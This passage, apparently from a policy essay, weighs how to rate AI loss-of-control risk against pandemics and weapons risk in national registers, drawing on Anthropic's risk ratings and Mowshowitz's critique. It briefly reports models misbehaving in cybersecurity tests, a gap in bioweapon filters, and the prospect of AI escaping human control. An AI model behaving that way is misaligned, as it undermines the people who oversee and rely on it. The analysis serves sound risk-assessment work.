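The shared rating doesn't establish that the three risks are about equal. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards do not prevent. It splits this into the chance that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. These parts could be the basis of a quantitative model, but Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can measure them. He also finds no strict definition separating "very low", "low"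 and "medium", and is inclined to call the misalignment risk medium.

Even with exact numbers, one rating could cover very different dangers. Suppose one threat has a 10% chance of occurring and would kill 1,000 people, but safeguards would prevent half the deaths. The expected toll is 50. Another has a 0.1% chance and would kill a million people, but safeguards would prevent 95% of the deaths. Its expected toll is also 50, although it could kill a thousand times as many people as the first if the safeguards failed completely.

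Two of the ratings also changed for different reasons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not cover the company's human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic used a model to search their messages, and staff then read the most suspicious conversations that had no obvious explanation. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but discovering this gap made Anthropic think it more likely that there were others.

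Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less sure of them. Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review the section, noted that senior staff had disagreed about this. The weapons rating, by contrast, changed because Anthropic found a hole in a safeguard. Engineers can fix a filter and check the old transcripts for damage, but it is much less clear what would restore confidence in an argument about what models might do.

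The ratings leave out some comparisons a national register would need. Mowshowitz points out that cyberattacks are not among the report's core threats, so readers cannot compare loss of control with the form of misuse that has the most evidence. The misalignment section also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, which could do great damage without misaligned intent. Anthropic considers both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. If a register used absolute risk for one threat and added risk for another, the two ratings would not be comparable.

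### The case for separate registers

Separate registers would let specialists use whatever method suits each risk. Health officials can draw on past outbreaks to estimate how fast a disease would spread, while people studying loss of control have to rely mostly on tests, near misses and argument. In a single register, a 1% estimate based on decades of records looks the same as one based on a few experts' guesses. Some entries also need updating more often than others. An estimate for river flooding may hold for years, but METR expected its finding about rogue deployments to become outdated within months.

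The UK already has specialist registers. The Health Security Risk Assessment (UK government, 2025), for example, covers health threats in more detail than the national register can. Both use the same kind of reasonable worst case, so officials can move between them fairly easily. The AI risk register that Jarvis described could relate to the national register in the same way if its scenarios and time periods were also compatible.

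The best objection to separate registers is that they only postpone the comparison. A finance ministry still has to divide its money between vaccines and AI monitoring, and without a written comparison, officials will make one informally, perhaps by giving more to whichever department argues better. Risks left off the main register may also get less attention. Emergency planners who read only the British register would find AI described as a gradual problem and might never rehearse for an AI escaping human control.

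That is a good reason to include loss of control in the main register, but not to give every risk a single score. Each specialist register could supply a short entry giving a range for the chance of crossing the same catastrophe line, whether the damage might be permanent, and the main kind of evidence behind the estimate. An entry for a pandemic might give 0.3% to 1%, and one for loss of control 0.01% to 2%. Ministers could not tell from those ranges which risk was greater, but they could see that the estimate for loss of control was far less certain, and might decide to pay for better evidence before choosing between them.
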